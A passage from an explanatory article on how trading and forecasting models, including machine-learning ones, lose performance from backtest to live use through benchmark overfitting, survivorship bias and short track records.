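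But the simple network scored higher on the newer data, and BINCTABL's lead over it shrank from about 35 points in the Finnish rerun to about 6 points in both US periods. This suggests that researchers had adapted the more elaborate models to the Finnish data. Many studies used the same ten days, usually with the last three as the test set, so the published scores probably partly reflect selection from repeated trials. The six best models on the Finnish data were also the six best on the US data overall, so their advantage was not only luck. A trading simulation on the 2021 data did not reliably produce profits.

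### Missing failures, missing successes and short records

Live records often omit strategies that failed. Banks withdraw products that attract few buyers or lose money, so a study of the products still on sale excludes them. According to *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, withdrawn strategies lost 90% of their backtested Sharpe ratio after launch, compared with 73% for those in the study by Suhonen and colleagues. Liu did not exclude strategies for poor results after launch, but the data omit those that banks tested and never launched.

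Some of the most successful models are probably missing from these records too. A trading firm with a profitable model has little reason to publish it, sell its rules or enter it in a contest, because imitators making the same trades could eliminate the profit. The records therefore come mainly from academics, members of the public and banks looking for customers. None of these studies isolates funds that trade on machine-learning forecasts, so they cannot show how the best of those funds have performed.

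Live records are also too short to judge most strategies individually. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31 would need about 42 years of returns before its expected result was two standard errors above zero. Over 4.6 years, about a quarter of such strategies would have a negative ratio by chance, not far below the 30% that Suhonen and colleagues found. Even a fall from 1.20 in the backtest to 0.31 live would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The decline is clear across 215 strategies, but an investor who held only one of them could not have ruled out bad luck.
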